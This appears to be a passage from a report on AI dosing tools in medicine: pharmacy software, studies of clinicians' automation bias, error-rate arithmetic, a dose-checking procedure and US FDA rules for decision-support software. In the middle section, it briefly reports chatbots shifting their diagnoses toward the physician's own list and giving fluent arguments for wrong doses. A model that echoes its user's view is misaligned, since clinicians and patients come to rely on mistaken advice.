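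A maximum dose also doesn't prevent the more dangerous error in adrenal insufficiency, which is giving too little steroid during illness, so a minimum is needed too. Limits also need to fit the situation, because a 60 mg maximum meant for daily tablets would block the 100 mg injection that treats an adrenal crisis. Someone has to be able to override a limit, and prescribers who encounter too many inappropriate limits learn to ignore them.

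Amazon Pharmacy's MEDIC, which the company's researchers described in 2024, is an early example of this design in daily use. It rewrites a prescriber's shorthand as instructions for the patient, so that "1 tab po bid" becomes "Take 1 tablet by mouth twice a day". A language model extracts the parts of the instruction, such as the dose, route and frequency. Code then assembles them according to pharmacy rules, and safety checks can block the suggested instructions.

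On 1,200 expert-reviewed prescriptions, two systems that relied more heavily on a language model produced about 1.5 and 4.4 times as many near misses as MEDIC. When the pharmacy used MEDIC in its live system, near misses fell by 33%. Near misses never reach the patient, so the 33% fall does not measure how many injuries MEDIC prevented. MEDIC also does not choose the dose, so if a doctor prescribes twice the right amount in clear and complete shorthand, it will write instructions for that amount.

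Later designs use code for more of the work. In the system from Zhong and colleagues described earlier, code does the whole calculation. Adding a reference table to the prompt, as Marton and colleagues did for opioids, helps, but the language model still does the arithmetic. Ingle and Sonwane propose a wearable levothyroxine pump with a maximum dose that its AI controller cannot override.

The evidence for these newer designs is weaker than for MEDIC. Zhong and colleagues tested their system on benchmark questions, Sharma and colleagues' levothyroxine controller has treated only simulated patients, and the wearable pump is still a proposal. Researchers could randomly assign clinicians to use the same system with or without fixed limits, then count the wrong doses that reach patients, including doses that are too low.

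## How often clinicians catch wrong advice when they check it

Fixed limits block some wrong doses, and a clinician has to catch the rest. That check has a failure rate of its own, which researchers can measure:

wrong doses acted on = recommendations × error rate × (1 − share caught)

If a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 5% of them are wrong, and clinicians catch 70% of the wrong ones, then 15 wrong doses get through (1,000 × 0.05 × 0.30).

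An error rate of 5% is a plausible guess for a language model with good sources. Reviewers for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, the study of Kenyan clinics, found invented or inaccurate content in 3.4% of 1,469 responses. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a model without drug references made errors on 42 of 213 prescriptions (19.7%), and 19 of those errors were bad dosing advice. When the researchers gave it drug references, the number fell to 10 (4.7%), and eight of those errors involved interactions.

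### When the system improves and the checking gets worse

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI model rarely makes errors, and so miss the few that occur. The table shows the possible effect on 1,000 recommendations. The shares of errors caught are invented, and the last column assumes that clinicians also reject 4% of correct doses.

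| Error rate | Share caught | Wrong doses acted on | Wrong doses rejected | Correct doses rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 15 | 35 | 38 |
| 2% | 70% | 6 | 14 | 39 |
| 2% | 25% | 15 | 5 | 39 |

Cutting the error rate from 5% to 2% does not reduce the number of wrong doses patients receive if the share of errors clinicians catch falls to 25%. The number could even rise, because a hospital that trusts its software will use it more. At 3,000 recommendations, the rates in the last row would result in 45 wrong doses.

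The last column matters because rejecting correct advice can also hurt a patient. A doctor who rejects a correct recommendation of 40 mg of hydrocortisone for a feverish woman and leaves her on 20 mg makes the more dangerous of the two possible mistakes. About half of all rejections are justified in the top row, but only about one in nine in the bottom row. A clinician who rejects advice from a reliable system is therefore usually wrong, but still has to find the five cases where the advice is incorrect.

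Acceptance rates do not show what share of wrong recommendations clinicians catch. In the Shanghai insulin trial, physicians accepted 752 of the software's 760 recommendations. They caught every error if the other eight were the only wrong ones, but at most a fifth of the errors if 40 were wrong. To measure the share caught, a hospital has to plant known errors in a test version of the software or have specialists review a sample of decisions afterwards.

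### Pharmacists with and without a language model

In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (2025), Ong, Jin and colleagues planted 91 prescribing errors in 40 invented but realistic cases from 16 specialties. Six hospital pharmacists in Singapore reviewed some cases alone and others with a report from the 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reviewer got credit for catching an error only if they named the drug and the problem and proposed a suitable fix that put the patient at no significant risk.

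| | Pharmacists alone | Model alone | Pharmacists with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors | 46% | 51% | 61% |
| Errors that could cause serious harm | About 44% | 52% | 66% |

The 44% comes from the paper's statement that the model raised accuracy on serious errors 1.5-fold. If the pharmacists and the model had missed serious errors independently, together they would have caught 1 − (0.56 × 0.48), or 73%. They caught 66%, so the pharmacists got most of the possible gain.

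For doses, however, pharmacists did worse with the model's help, dealing correctly with 43% of inappropriate regimens compared with 52% on their own. The model's report may have led some of them to abandon a right answer, because they could not have done worse if they had kept all their own findings and added the model's. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing practice varies between countries and hospitals, and that the model was trained on general text. At these rates, pharmacists in the example of 1,000 recommendations would let through 24 wrong doses without the model's help and 28 or 29 with it.

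Chance could explain much of this. There were only six pharmacists, they saw different cases in each round, and the overall differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The pharmacists missed about half the errors when they worked alone, even though they had about 12 minutes per case, far more than the workloads of hundreds or thousands of prescriptions a day mentioned earlier would allow. They also raised many false alarms. With the model, 43% of the problems they reported were not on the expert panel's list, compared with 48% without it.

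Prescribers made these errors, which were taken from the hospital's own incident and intervention records. When an AI system proposes a wrong dose, it also gives a fluent argument for it, which may make the error harder to catch.

### Wrong alerts in electronic prescribing

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a suggestion because a machine made it. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues looked for it in 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training. Each student prescribed for nine fictional patients, whose drug lists each included one clear mistake, such as a harmful dose or a dangerous interaction.

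For three patients, the software gave no alerts. For three others, it correctly warned about the mistake. For the remaining three, it missed the mistake and warned about a safe drug instead.

| Alerts | Students missed the real mistake | Students left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The students knew the alerts were occasionally wrong. They had instructions to double-check every time and a trusted drug reference on the same screen. Even so, the share of mistakes they caught fell from 51% to 22% when the alerts were wrong.

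Neither longer drug lists nor interruptions changed this effect. That is a little surprising, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. Lyell and colleagues varied the amount of information in a case but always kept the reference one click away, so any one drug may have been as easy to verify in the long cases as in the short ones.

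By the counts in the paper, wrong alerts increased missed wrong doses per scenario by about a fifth and missed wrong drugs by about 85%. The increase may have been smaller for doses because the students were already missing most of the wrong ones.

The same numbers also support using alerts. If the software failed for 5% of patients with a mistake on their list, students would miss 0.95 × 8.3% + 0.05 × 77.8%, or about 12% of mistakes, compared with 49% without alerts. Students would miss more mistakes with the software than without it only if it failed for at least 59% of these patients. But this calculation assumes people react to rare failures as these students did to frequent ones, and AHRQ's warning suggests they would do worse.

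Automation bias also affects real treatment. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of heart tracings that computers misread as atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

### Doctors given wrong advice by a chatbot

The clearest experiment with a language model took place in Lahore, Pakistan, where Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to each of 44 physicians. The physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the cases. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened through the day and the antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable muscle disease. The chatbot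 suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case.

The researchers had planted that error. Half the physicians could consult accurate advice on all six cases, while the other half could consult advice that contained errors on three of them. The group with some flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. If they also scored 84.9% on the three cases with sound advice, they averaged about 62% on the flawed ones, a drop of 23 points. Using the chatbot, GPT-4o, was optional, and about 70% of the physicians used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

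This trial cannot show whether training in AI affects automation bias, although *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) concludes from it that training made no difference. As Bihorac notes, every physician took the course, so there was no untrained group to compare them with, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

In another experiment that Ashoo describes, from September 2026, junior clinicians read medical information written by GPT-4o that contained invented or false statements. They detected 15.8% of these statements, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did not do better when the stakes were higher. If clinicians caught wrong doses at that rate, they would miss 42 of the 50 in the example. The encounters were simulated, and the clinicians were inexperienced, so senior staff might catch more.

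Experience seems to help clinicians catch wrong advice, at least with X-rays. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study of 27 radiologists who rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
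|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers still got more than half of those 12 mammograms wrong, although some of these were presumably difficult anyway.

Showing clinicians the AI's reasoning has not reliably helped them catch wrong advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had seen a misleading answer did no better after also seeing how the model had reached it. Bihorac reports a similar result from a 2023 study of 457 US clinicians. Biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used recovered little of the loss. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied 111 medical students in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy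 and confidence calibration* and found that misleading explanations reduced accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

Doctors can also fail to use good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 along with their usual references. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who could consult it gained little of its advantage.

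Nearly all these experiments concern diagnosis. A wrong dose is easier to check in one respect, because clinicians can compare it with the number in a drug reference. But it is also easier to overlook, because 45 mL and 4.5 mL look more alike on the page than the names of two diseases, such as ALS and myasthenia gravis.

### Whether a doctor's errors and a chatbot's errors add up

W. Michael Brode argued in a 2026 review in JAMA Internal Medicine that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's do not cancel out. In *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, a newsletter for clinicians, Seugling (2026) writes that they "stack".

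Whether clinicians catch wrong advice depends on how closely their errors are related to the AI's. Suppose a doctor would choose a wrong dose for 20 patients in 100 and a chatbot would for 10. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong for only 2 patients, and the chatbot's disagreement gives the doctor a reason to reconsider the other 18 wrong doses. But if the doctor mentions the dose in the question and the chatbot agrees with half of the wrong ones, both are wrong for 10 patients, and the agreement reassures the doctor.

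Some evidence suggests that chatbots' answers shift toward what physicians and patients tell them. Bihorac describes a trial by researchers at Stanford and Microsoft in which 70 US physicians worked through cases with an AI system. The system's answer included all three of the physician's possible diagnoses in 48% of exchanges when it was given the physician's list first, compared with 3% when it answered first. This was an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges, and the system may have repeated some lists because they were correct. Zuo (2026) found that patients' biased accounts of their illness made models less accurate, and that changing the prompt helped little. Separating the conversation from the diagnostic reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 to 39 percentage points for most of the models.

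A doctor and a chatbot can also make the same dosing error when both are missing a relevant fact. If the doctor forgets that a patient has started crinecerfont, the chatbot will not have that information either, and their answers may agree because neither accounts for the drug.

Still, evidence from a wider range of tasks does not support the strongest reading of Brode's claim. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review of 106 experiments, not all of them medical. People with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, so the AI must have corrected more errors than it added. But on average the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two alone. The Singapore pharmacists beat that average on serious errors, because with the model they did better than either the model or pharmacists alone. They still caught fewer than they could have if their errors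 had been independent of the model's. It would be fairer to say that the errors of doctor and chatbot cancel less than one would hope, and that they add up when both share a false starting point.

Brode recommends that clinicians form their own assessment before consulting AI and that developers build this step into the software. Two experiments that Bihorac describes give limited support for this approach. In the Stanford and Microsoft trial, reasoning scores averaged 82% when the physician went first and 85% when the AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the other experiment, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI system grew less reliable, and recording their own judgement first did not make them more accurate overall.

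Many doctors say they already work this way. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee GPs in Germany, one trainee said of a chatbot's suggestions, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

### Double checks and overridden alerts

Hospitals had two safeguards against wrong doses long before chatbots, and both have a mixed record.

In an independent double check, a second person works out the answer without seeing the first person's, and the two answers are compared. If two nurses each get 5% of calculations wrong for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong for at most 0.25% of doses, and their wrong answers will often differ. If the second nurse instead reviews the first nurse's answer and catches 70% of the errors, 1.5% of doses will still be wrong, six times as many.

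A 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues in BMJ Quality & Safety found too little evidence to say that having two people check a drug before giving it prevents more errors than having one person check it. Most of the studies they reviewed did not establish whether the second check was independent.

A doctor who approves a dose after reading an AI system's recommendation is like a nurse who checks a calculation after seeing the answer. To make the check independent, the doctor would have to choose a dose before asking the system and leave it out of the question. "What should this patient take during a fever?" leaves the dose out, while "Is 30 mg a day right?" encourages the system to agree.

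The other safeguard is the automatic drug alert, which clinicians usually override. A 2006 systematic review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, and Ong and colleagues cite a rate as high as 95%. In the English cardiology study described earlier, the rate was 69%.

Even a careful clinician can have a high override rate. If 50 of 1,000 alerts matter, a perfect clinician would override the other 950, a rate of 95%. A clinician who overrode 950 alerts at random would heed only two or three of the 50 that matter. Telling these two clinicians apart requires reviewing the overridden alerts one by one.

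By contrast, the medical students overrode correct alerts only 8.3% of the time, probably because every correct alert they saw concerned a serious mistake. People learn to ignore software that gives too many pointless warnings, but after seeing accurate warnings they learn to obey it even when it is wrong.

### A check in eight steps

The feverish man described earlier has congenital adrenal hyperplasia, and his usual dose of hydrocortisone while on crinecerfont is 15 mg a day. Suppose an AI tool recommends 30 mg a day. The table shows what each step of a full check would reveal and how well evidence supports it.

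| Step | What the doctor finds | Support for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the inputs | The question left out crinecerfont and did not say whether he is vomiting | Expert judgement, backed by tests in which models misread or lacked patient data |
| Choose a dose before reading the answer | His sick-day dose used to be 60 mg | Experiments in diagnosis, with no clear gain in accuracy |
| Open the cited source | It does say to double the dose | Expert judgement |
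| Recalculate | 2 × 15 mg is 30 mg | Code reduced models' arithmetic errors in tests |
| Compare with limits | 30 mg is below the 40 mg minimum in one British rule | Correct alerts reduced missed mistakes from 49% to 8% in a simulation |
| Look for what is missing | No end date and no instruction to inject if he vomits | Expert judgement; most severe errors in NOHARM were omissions |
| Plan monitoring | Somebody should call him that evening | Trials for drugs such as vancomycin, which have a blood test to guide them |
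| Record the decision | The dose given and why it differs from the advice | Expert judgement |

Most people would probably think to open the source and repeat the calculation, but the wrong dose passes both checks. The doctor catches it by confirming the inputs, remembering the old sick-day dose or applying a minimum. Repeating the calculation would catch a different error, such as the chatbot's confusion of 4.5 mL with 45 mL, but confirming the inputs might not, because every fact about the baby could be correct.

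Confirming the inputs now includes checking what the software took from the medical record. In December 2026, OpenEvidence announced that it would offer any US practice a free version connected to patients' records. Seugling advises users to compare the information the tool pulled with the chart. The record can also be incomplete, so the doctor sometimes has to ask the patient. For example, insulin was missing from the GP record of the woman with type 1 diabetes.

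Doctors who don't know a drug will find it hard to choose a dose before seeing the AI's answer, and they are often the ones who ask. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) describes a study of 271 million questions that US clinicians sent to OpenEvidence. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of the questions fell outside the clinician's own field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. An emergency doctor who has never treated congenital adrenal hyperplasia may have no useful dose in mind to compare with the AI's. A rough range from a drug reference or a call to the patient's specialist would work instead.

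Working through a case before seeing the AI's answer may also help doctors keep the skill they need to check it. Bihorac describes a study that analyzed results from 389 Chinese medical students. One AI system gave students answers on request, and another only asked them to explain their reasoning. A week after the researchers withdrew both systems, 24.6% of the students who had started with only reasoning prompts solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4% of those who could get answers from the start. Only 9% of the students who had worked without AI solved it, so keeping doctors away from AI does not look like a good way to preserve their skills, though these results come from a single case.

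Ashoo divides checking a source into three tasks: confirming that the reference exists and contains the claim, judging whether the model interpreted it correctly, and deciding whether the conclusion applies to this patient. The first takes a minute if the software shows its sources. Even this quick check should often find unsupported claims, since Ashoo cites a 2026 study of three OpenAI models, including GPT-5, in which evidence supported only 60% to 65% of what the models wrote. The third task requires the most knowledge, and it is the one that would have exposed the problem with the 30 mg dose.

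Doctors probably need a written checklist to notice when advice is missing. The medical students missed most mistakes that the software had not flagged, because the absence of a warning looks like approval. For steroid replacement, doctors can use the checklist given earlier. The Seattle hospital made one item on that checklist compulsory in its order form, which takes less effort than relying on every doctor to remember it.

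### When a full check takes too long

Ashoo objects that an AI system saves a doctor no work, and there is little reason to use it, if the doctor has to read the studies, interpret them and reach an independent conclusion to know whether the system is right.

This seems correct for some tasks. Suppose a tool saves four minutes on each dose compared with looking everything up, and a full check takes five. Using the tool and checking all 1,000 recommendations would take nearly 17 hours longer than working without it. Even without a compulsory check, physicians in Goh and colleagues' study saved little time with GPT-4. They spent 519 seconds a case with it and 565 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

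The usual reply is to check riskier recommendations more thoroughly. Suppose an error would be dangerous in 100 of the 1,000 recommendations, and 5% of recommendations are wrong at every level of risk. Also suppose a full check catches 80% of errors and a one-minute check catches 40%.

| | Full check on everything | Full check on the risky 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking time | 83 hours | 23 hours |
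| Dangerous wrong doses acted on | 1 | 1 |
| Other wrong doses acted on | 9 | 27 |

Matching the check to the risk saves 60 hours but lets through 18 more of the less dangerous errors. Many hospitals would accept that, particularly if tired staff would otherwise check everything poorly.

Choosing the 100 is the weak point. The junior clinicians who read GPT-4o's output were no better at detecting false statements when the stakes were high, so the hospital can't rely on doctors to adjust their effort unprompted and has to set the rule beforehand. It could require a full check for drugs with a low therapeutic index, for small children and people with failing kidneys, and for anyone with adrenal insufficiency who is ill. Errors of omission are easy to misclassify because advice to do nothing looks harmless. The NHS patient with a blood sodium of 123 got that advice, and sorting recommendations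 by the size of the proposed dose change would have put her in the group for a quick check.

Another reply is that the software need not be meant to save time. The doctor could order a dose as usual while the software calculates its own without seeing the order, interrupting only if the two doses differ by more than a set amount. If the doctor and the software are each wrong 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, they would disagree on about 95 of 1,000 orders, and both would be wrong on two or three. The doctor would then spend the extra minutes on about a tenth of the orders instead of all of them.

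Ong and colleagues did not test this arrangement, since their pharmacists read the model's report along with the case. The doctor would also have to decide whether the software is right in each disagreement. The software would be wrong in half of them, and when students in Lyell and colleagues' study received wrong alerts about a safe drug, they followed the alerts nearly two-thirds of the time.

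## What US, European and British rules require before a recommendation is used

Almost no rule requires a clinician to perform a check like the eight-step one above. Device law mostly governs what software makers must build, test and disclose. The duty to check a dose before a patient takes it comes from older rules on prescribing, dispensing and negligence, which apply whether the dose came from a chatbot, a handbook or a colleague.

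### The US test for software that is not a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, which can include software that recommends a treatment. Device makers often need the agency's permission to sell their products. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software for professionals, but only if it meets all four criteria in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued with a small correction on 29 January, explains how the agency applies these criteria.

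| Criterion | What the law requires | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors | One blood glucose result from a laboratory | Readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Medical information | It works from patient information or sources such as guidelines, studies and drug labels | A potassium result in the patient's record | Information that nobody can trace to an accepted source |
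| Recommendation | It supports a health professional's decision | A ranked list of treatments for atrial fibrillation | Advice addressed to a patient |
| Independent review | The professional can review the basis for the advice and need not rely mainly on the software | A guideline shown next to the patient's own data | A sepsis alarm |

A health professional here is anyone with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care, so nurses and pharmacists count as well as doctors.

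The inputs criterion creates some doubt about whether model-informed dosing software is exempt. One vancomycin level is ordinary medical information, but the FDA counts repeated measurements of a signal as a pattern. In the FDA's examples, software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a day's series of blood tests is a device, whereas software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and lists options for intravenous fluids is exempt. A program that fits a model to two or three vancomycin levels falls somewhere between these examples.

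### What the professional should be able to see

To meet the independent-review criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide:

- its purpose, and the professionals and patients it is for
- the data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they must be
- a plain-language description of how the maker developed and tested the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
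- the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any data that are missing, corrupted or unexpected.

The last item might have helped the man whose hydrocortisone dose fell after he started crinecerfont, but only if the developer had made recent dose changes a required input. Otherwise, the software could not have flagged that this information was missing.

The FDA's examples show how much detail it expects a tool to give users. One hypothetical tool recommends follow-up after a mammogram, and its maker discloses that it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites. It still counts as a device because the doctor cannot see which facts from the record it used, which of them mattered most, or whether the maker tested it on separate data. Another tool ranks depression treatments using published studies. It also counts as a device, because users cannot open the full study reports or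 see which studies best match the patient. A cancer-drug tool that provides both is exempt. A dosing tool that cites a paper its users cannot read may therefore fail to qualify for the exemption, even if the citation is accurate.

The statute binds developers, but the guidance only advises them on how to comply. Instead of these disclosures, they may use another method that lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA adds that some developers may need to test with users whether their method works.

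### When only one option is suitable

Software that gives a specific instruction fails the recommendation criterion, because the FDA does not count directing a decision as "supporting" it. Under the 2026 guidance, however, the FDA intends to use enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion. The product is still legally a device, but the agency does not plan to enforce the device rules against it. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

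The distinction matters to a company deciding whether to build such a product. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA could have read the criterion more broadly, but that using enforcement discretion instead lets it change its mind later.

The guidance gives no example of a tool that calculates a routine dose in milligrams for a professional, so developers have to guess how the policy applies. It is fairly easy to apply to apixaban, because the FDA accepts recommendations that match a drug's current label, and the label allows one dose, 2.5 mg twice a day, for the 82-year-old woman in the first section. Vancomycin is harder because several doses may be appropriate. If a program recommends 1,400 mg a day and 1,500 mg would do just as well, a strict reader could say the discretion does not apply. The developer could avoid the question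 by showing a range.

The US label for hydrocortisone tablets gives a starting range of 20 to 240 mg a day because it covers uses from hormone replacement to treating severe inflammation. An AI tool could stay within that range and still recommend ten times the dose a patient needs.

### Urgent decisions

The FDA does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet the independent-review criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It also notes that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. Because such software fails this criterion, it does not qualify for the FDA's enforcement discretion for software that gives a single option.

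Two examples in the guidance involve the heart drug digoxin. Software can be exempt if it flags low potassium or magnesium, either of which makes the drug more toxic, when a doctor prescribes digoxin. But software is a device if it uses symptoms, diagnosis and the digoxin level in the blood to identify likely poisoning and then indicates treatment with the antidote, because it gives a specific instruction and supports an urgent decision.

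The guidance also gives the example of a calculator that helps people with diabetes work out a bolus of insulin (a dose taken all at once) from the carbohydrate in the meal, their blood sugar beforehand and their expected physical activity. The calculator is a device because the user is a patient and the decision is urgent.

The FDA does not specify how many hours separate an urgent decision from a routine one. It would not enforce the rules against software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from a few ordinary measurements, but it would regulate the same software if the prediction covered the next 24 hours. Gonzalez and Newberger say it is unclear where the cutoff lies between these two cases. For a patient with adrenal insufficiency and a mild fever, the decision might be needed within an hour or might wait until the evening, depending on whether she starts to vomit.

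In its correction of 29 January, the FDA removed wording about this exclusion that it had left behind when it moved urgency out of the recommendation criterion. Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm in an FDA presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that urgency still counts under the independent-review criterion. Software has to meet all four criteria, so the move makes little practical difference.

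### Four steroid cases

The guidance has no example about steroid replacement, so the classifications below are inferences from the FDA's criteria rather than agency decisions. The details of a real product could change them.

| Recommendation | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An endocrinologist sees options for a routine fludrocortisone adjustment, with the guideline and blood results behind them | Not a device | Meets all four criteria |
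| The endocrinologist sees the same options with no basis | Device | No independent review |
| An emergency doctor sees an instruction to inject hydrocortisone into a vomiting patient | Device | Urgent, and a specific instruction |
| A patient receives a sick-day dose on a phone | Device | The user is not a professional |

In a routine case, suppose a woman with Addison's disease takes 0.1 mg of fludrocortisone a day. She feels dizzy when she stands up and has low sodium and high renin. The software lists two options: raise the dose to 0.15 mg, or first check whether she has been missing tablets. It shows the relevant guideline passage and its date, and warns that her potassium result is three months old. If it showed only "0.15 mg", its maker would have to rely on the FDA's enforcement discretion and argue that no other option was appropriate.

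The exemption depends on what the professional can inspect, not on how often the dose is right. If the explanation is removed, the same software becomes a device and can't reach clinics without FDA review, however accurate it is. A tool that explains bad advice well could avoid that review. However, Congress allowed the health secretary, after giving notice and taking comments, to bring an exempt function back under device rules if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

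In the vomiting case, the software recommends injecting 100 mg of hydrocortisone, the advice that experts dispute least. The FDA would still regulate the software, because the doctor has no time to examine its reasoning. That seems sensible, since the same urgency would make it hard for the doctor to notice if the software had confused one patient with another. A system that only displays an emergency plan already written by the patient's specialist is probably exempt, because Congress also excluded software that just stores or displays records.

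If one product includes both the routine adjustment and the emergency instruction, the FDA examines only the device function, although it can consider how that function interacts with the exempt one.

### Advice sent to patients

The FDA says that software which supports or provides recommendations to patients or carers meets the definition of a device, however well its recommendations are explained. It then uses its other policies to decide whether to enforce the rules. Under its *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2019), it generally does not enforce them for low-risk apps that help people manage a condition without suggesting a specific treatment. This includes an app that reminds a patient to take the 10 mg of hydrocortisone her doctor prescribed, but not one that calculates a new dose because she has a fever.

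Regulators treat general chatbots differently because a product's status depends largely on what its maker intends it for. According to MedTech Dive, commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's authority. It also reported in September 2026 that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI in them, but none that used generative AI, which produces text or images. A sick-day steroid calculator sold to patients would fall under the FDA's authority, while ChatGPT can answer the same question without any review, even though a wrong answer from either is equally dangerous.

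The FDA has started to consider rules for devices that use generative AI. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that proposes no policy changes. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes its method for rating risk, which combines the severity of a wrong output with how much the software does by itself. The scale for the software's role has four levels:

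- non-directive, such as a summary of the guideline on sick-day doses
- action-directing, such as "inject 100 mg now"
- taking action under a professional's supervision, such as preparing an order for a doctor to sign
- fully autonomous, such as adjusting a pump with nobody watching.

(The steroid and pump examples are illustrations and do not come from the FDA.) The agency might then test a product somewhat as medical schools test students, first with standard questions and then with real cases. For example, the software could run alongside normal care without affecting patients.

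The paper also raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if it is monitored more closely afterwards. This would work poorly for steroid advice. At the Norwegian rate of 3.2 crises per 100 person-years, 100 users of a tool would have about three crises a year even if its advice had no effect. Six or more would occur by chance in about one year in ten, so a doubling of the risk could go unnoticed for years.

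*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA's discussion paper does not settle which uses of generative AI make a product a device. Comments on the paper closed on 19 October. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year. Covington notes, however, that after a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance took years.

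### Whether the 2026 guidance went too far

The 2022 guidance included a warning that people are more likely to accept a single answer than to choose carefully from a list. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software* that the FDA removed this warning in 2026. The agency also dropped its position that a risk score for a specific disease always fails the recommendation criterion. It made these changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual. They question whether the agency has to some extent put innovation ahead of patient safety.

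In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, University of Maryland safety researchers Goodman and Morgan (2026) worry that many generative AI tools that would probably have needed FDA approval under the old policy could now reach clinics without it. They argue that making an answer traceable is not enough, and that researchers need to learn how much information a tool should give a doctor, and when.

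Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner at the time, said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". He argued that companies and investors need predictable rules, that doctors can choose among competing products, and that the agency's old methods don't suit software that keeps improving. Some lawyers said the earlier guidance went beyond what Congress had authorised and in effect regulated the practice of medicine.

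Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revised guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental move towards deregulation.

For steroid dosing, Covington's view seems more accurate. The unexplained recommendation, the emergency instruction and the patient's phone app were all devices under the 2022 guidance and still are. The change mainly affects the endocrinologist's tool if it gives one dose instead of several. The experiments in the previous section show that people follow wrong advice from a machine, but they did not compare a single answer with a list, so they don't establish that the FDA removed a useful protection. A list of three doses would not help the man on crinecerfont if the software calculated all three from his reduced daily dose.

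*From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on legal liability, raises the more basic objection that no language model can meet the independent-review criterion. It argues that a model's answer is really based on a long series of word probabilities, which no doctor can inspect, and that any explanation the model offers is just more output. It adds that a citation may be invented or may not support the claim.

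The argument about probabilities probably sets too strict a standard. The FDA recommends that developers summarize the general method, and it lists AI techniques among the methods they might name. A doctor who can see the guideline, the patient's usual dose and the multiplication can judge a recommendation of 30 mg without knowing how the model generated its wording. The argument about citations is stronger, because a developer can display a source for every sentence without ensuring that the sources support the advice.

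FDA review would not guarantee thorough testing either. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices the agency had approved by August 2024. Of these devices, 24% lacked clinical performance studies, and only 2% of the investigations were randomised trials.

### Who has to check the dose

The four criteria apply to software and require its developer to make a review possible, but they do not require anyone to carry one out. The FDA's guidance does not regulate clinical practice (Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance, *FDA CDS Guidance*, 2026). An endocrinologist who accepts the fludrocortisone recommendation without opening the guideline does not violate section 520(o).

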